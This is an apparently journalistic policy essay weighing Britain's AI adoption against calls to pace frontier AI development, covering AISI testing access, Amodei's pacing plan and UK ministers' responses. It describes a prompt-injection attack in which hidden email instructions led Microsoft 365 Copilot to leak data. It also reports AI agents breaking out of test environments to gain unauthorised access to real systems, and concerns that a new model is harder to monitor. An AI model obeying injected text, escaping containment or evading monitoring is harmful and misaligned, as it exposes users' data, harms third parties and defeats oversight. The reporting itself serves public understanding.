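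Britain's spies seem to need little persuading to adopt AI. "We're with the labs, we are alive to the algorithms," Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence agency MI6, told the Doha Forum on 5 December, according to Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026). Public hostility is less likely to hold them back than it is a hospital, because they choose and use their tools in secret. It might still affect them if it led to tighter surveillance law or a shortage of data centres in Britain. Blair's case for adoption is therefore strong in intelligence, but a techlash poses little threat to adoption there.

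### Finding and fixing software flaws

The case for AI in cyber defence is at least as good. Large programs contain mistakes that let an intruder in, and attackers and defenders search for the same ones. AI makes the search much cheaper. DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of a contest for automated defenders in 2025. The competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $150 a task.

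Attackers will use AI whether or not their victims do. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that Claude had carried out most of the work. Banning chatbots would not have made an organisation safer from these attacks. A government that kept AI from its own security staff would weaken its defences without stopping attackers from using it.

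To give defenders a head start, Anthropic first offered Mythos, a model especially good at cybersecurity, to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In July 2026 the White House set up a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities, as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

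A head start is little use to an organisation that is slow to install fixes. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, which were running unpatched or outdated systems. Using AI to find a hundred more flaws doesn't help such a hospital. It may make things worse, because each published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can help them work out how to exploit it before the hospital installs the fix.

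So defenders need AI, but they also need more technicians and newer computers. The security argument covers only a small part of AI adoption. A government could give its security teams the best models available and still introduce AI slowly in schools and benefit offices.

### New points of attack

Every AI system that a public body installs gives attackers another target. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model will process. The model may follow that instruction because it receives its owner's instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart.

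In 2025 the security firm Aim Security showed how this could work against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which British civil servants had been trying out. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it might read the email and leak confidential data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it.

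Human clerks fall for fraudulent emails too, so AI can be an improvement without being perfect. But a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every copy, whereas a fraudster has to fool clerks one by one. The harm also depends on what the system can do. An assistant that only drafts letters can embarrass a council if it is tricked, but an agent that can pay invoices can also send the council's money to fraudsters.

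In a 2025 assessment of the years to 2027, the National Cyber Security Centre (the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations) expected a growing divide between organisations that kept up with AI-enabled threats and those that did not, which supports Blair. But it also expected the spread of AI through the country's infrastructure to give attackers more targets, especially where security was poor. That is a reason to adopt AI carefully, which usually means more slowly.

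Dependence on foreign suppliers is a separate risk because it can cause harm without an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update to security software from the American company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted GP surgeries in England. A state that ran its services on one or two American models would be exposed to similar accidents and to decisions made in Washington.

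The second danger has become real. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July 2026 the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use the newest American models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases.

Blair set out the Tony Blair Institute's answer to this in January, when he wrote that "no state can dominate every layer of the AI stack", meaning everything from power stations and chips to models and applications. He advised countries to gain leverage over the rest by making themselves indispensable somewhere in the stack, for example through their data, talent or regulatory standards. Britain's best candidate is arguably the AI Security Institute (AISI), but its leverage proved limited in September.

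### The White House and AISI

Leading AI companies have let AISI test new models before release since the government set it up in 2023. Bloomberg calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Its testing has uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and other countries' institutes use its testing software. But the companies take part voluntarily.

On 24 September, three days after Blair's warning, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the United States made the request because it wanted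 to secure its own systems before its partners received the models, and also "because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1 from AISI and limited it to American organisations. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) treated this as a sign that President Trump was softening towards international work on AI safety.

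Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI was already without access to at least one model before the first report, so the interruption probably lasted longer.

The American explanation supports part of Blair's argument. If a new model can find flaws in a country's systems, the countries that get it first can repair theirs first, so late access is a security risk. But British reluctance did not cause the delay, since the government wanted the models and had the staff to test them. Faster adoption in British offices would not have changed AISI's access, and would have left more of the country depending on the same companies.

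Giving AISI a legal right to test models would be of limited help. Parliament could forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but it couldn't make an American company defy its own government. The company might respond by releasing the model in Britain later, or not at all.

### The case for pacing the frontier

Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). People had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

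ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, who had just left one of Anthropic's safety teams, on why such people feel trapped. He explained that if a careful company stops, a less careful one takes its place, but if the careful company carries on, it may take part in enormous harm. His account suggests that each company could sincerely prefer to slow down and still develop AI as fast as it can because it can't trust the others to slow down too.

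The call for restraint began outside the industry. The Elders, a group of former presidents and other public figures that Nelson Mandela founded, called ungoverned AI an existential threat in 2024 and issued a declaration in March 2026, half a year before Coxon resigned. In the week of the resignation, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place before it was too late.

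Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September gives the most detailed argument for slowing down. He argues first that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now does more of the work of building its successors, and that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Second, he argues that the summer showed what poorly controlled AI does. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

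The worst of these incidents, which involved a group of OpenAI's agents, hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, and that one could exist within six to twelve months. Some researchers object to calling the agents "rogue", because they were pursuing a goal that people had set. The objection is fair, but the incident is no less worrying, because companies routinely set goals for agents.

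Amodei also makes a good case that researchers could now use the extra time. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so there was little to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and Amodei believes another year or two of this work would greatly reduce the risk.

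The comparison can also be used to argue against Amodei's plan. If researchers learned little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may also learn little from the models of 2026 about systems far more capable than people. Testing may also be getting harder. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports concerns that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, is harder to monitor for misbehaviour than earlier models.

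In his first example, Amodei thinks a swarm that took over the internet might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even $500 billion would be less than half of 1 per cent of the world's annual output, which exceeds $110 trillion. If AI eventually made a country 10 per cent more productive, as in the earlier illustration, a three-year delay in adoption would cost Britain alone more than $500 billion. The economic case for pacing therefore rests mainly on the worse disasters that Amodei fears would follow, whose probability nobody can measure. The case is also stronger because Amodei's plan is much milder than a three-year halt to adoption.

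The plan has three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, including desks, badges and laptops. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents, somewhat like the supervisors regulators place inside large banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

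Sam Altman's support was narrower than some headlines suggested. He promptly committed OpenAI to the embedded evaluators, which do little to slow a company unless it acts on what they find. By December OpenAI also wanted to pace development, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

At the end of November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and general pacing of the frontier. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

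Others think this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the research group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China.

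The two disagree most about how long safety research will take. If Amodei is right that a year or two of research would help a great deal, American companies could manage a slowdown largely by themselves. If the research takes ten years and only the United States slows down, China would take the lead before the work was finished.

### Who would set the pace

Jensen Huang rejected the premise, calling forecasts of human extinction within the decade unscientific. He is right that nobody can test such a forecast in advance, but Amodei's argument doesn't depend on one, since it starts from incidents that had already happened. Huang also wanted speed only if safety did not suffer. He and Amodei therefore disagree about whether safety is already suffering at the present speed, a factual question that outside evaluators could help to settle.

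David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, had attacked Amodei's ideas about regulation in August. He compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the American offices where drivers queue for their licences, and argued that it would make models wait for approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Waiting for approval is a real drawback, but Americans accept it for new medicines and aircraft, so the objection is decisive only if AI is less dangerous than those or the race with China matters more.

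Other critics accept that AI needs restraint but don't trust Amodei to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf asks why the industry should police itself. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes the warning seriously but argues against using it as "cover for entrenching US labs" or for more rivalry with Beijing.

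Whether pacing protects the leading companies depends on the rule. If every company has to wait six months between models, the company in front keeps its lead. Expensive audits also favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would let the others catch up, because the leader would reach it first.

Companies can't simply agree on such rules among themselves. American antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from jointly limiting what they sell, and it might forbid even a pause agreed for safety, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Amodei therefore wants the government to grant waivers. That would be risky without public oversight, since a waiver could also protect an ordinary cartel.

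China has its own reasons for suspicion. Amodei wrote that pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he wants to keep the export controls that deny China the best chips. Chinese leaders could reasonably read this as a proposal that China slow down while staying behind. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) examined the proposal within two days. Lifland's plan does more to address Chinese suspicion, because the United States would pause before negotiations began, at some sacrifice to itself.

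### What would slow both

Blair and Amodei disagree less than the week's headlines implied, because Blair was talking about AI adoption and Amodei about frontier development. Amodei expects AI to cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and wants people to have those benefits. Blair's reported warning doesn't show what he thinks of embedded evaluators or a speed limit on AI development in California.

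The one real conflict is between the Tony Blair Institute's July call for "leadership at the frontier" and any American slowdown that rivals don't join. For Britain, this conflict is mostly theoretical.

The summer's incidents show why the two questions need separate answers. The AI broke into other organisations' systems while its developers were testing it, and those organisations had no say in the tests. Better containment by the developers might have prevented the break-ins, but keeping AI out of British hospitals would not have.

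Some measures would nevertheless slow both development and adoption, and Blair's warning applies to these more directly.

| Measure | Effect on frontier development | Effect on adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Small, unless they find problems | Almost none |
| Speed limit on self-improving AI | Direct | Better models arrive later |
| Government approval before release | Some, because companies earn less from new models while they wait | New models arrive later; existing ones stay available |
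| National halt on data centres in the United States | Large | Large, through scarce and expensive computing |
| Limits on foreign access to American models | Small | Large abroad |
| Human review of automated benefit decisions | Almost none | Slower in that one use |

The arguments for and against requiring approval before release are the most evenly balanced. Approval would delay better tools for hospitals and for the people who defend their networks. It would also delay criminals who rent the same models, though not those who use a stolen or freely downloadable one. A slowdown therefore helps defenders if it also restricts attackers and gives defenders early access, but harms them if attackers carry on as before.

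The White House's treatment of AISI probably did more to slow access to new models in Britain than the British public's hostility to AI did that autumn. Washington acted out of concern for US security, not in response to a British techlash.

### What the British government did next

In his first conference speech as Labour leader, in late September, Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. He wants a "new global code" that captures AI's benefits and recognises its risks. Ministers were much less keen on a new law at home. Breese (2026) reported in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

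Narayan said at the same conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

Neither obstacle is a safety rule. The government is trying to remove the first because it wants more data centres. Parliament could remove the second by changing copyright law, as AI companies have long asked. More importantly, a dangerous model built in California could still harm people in Leeds. Narayan is right that a British ban on building superintelligence would change little by itself, but that is no argument against rules on testing, reporting incidents or selling models in Britain.

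On 1 October Narayan also criticised "doomerism", a dismissive word for the belief that AI is likely to end in catastrophe. His tone was closer to Blair's than to Coxon's, though this doesn't show that Blair influenced him. Eight days later Trump's new AI task force told developers to report security incidents, although his government had long resisted binding rules. In November British MPs were still listing the lack of such a duty among the gaps in Britain's rules.

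By the end of November Burnham was calling for guardrails on AI. This is compatible with Narayan's position if the guardrails are international, and it fits how Britain had divided the problem since September, treating adoption as domestic policy and frontier risk as a matter for diplomacy. The division makes some sense for a country that uses far more frontier AI than it builds, but Britain would have no law of its own to fall back on if the diplomacy failed.

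Metreweli, the MI6 chief, warned on 5 December of "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead" and called for a global agreement, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026). Inquisitr reported that MI6 is tracking the risk that rogue actors will use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, or to attack national infrastructure and the encryption that protects the world's payments. Britain would face all of these threats regardless of how much AI its own offices used.

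Agreement at the G20 will be difficult because the group works by consensus, and either the United States or China could block a code or water it down. Washington has, however, set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord has backed steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Britain's record is mixed. It persuaded both powers to sign a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023, but in February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration, which China and dozens of other countries supported.
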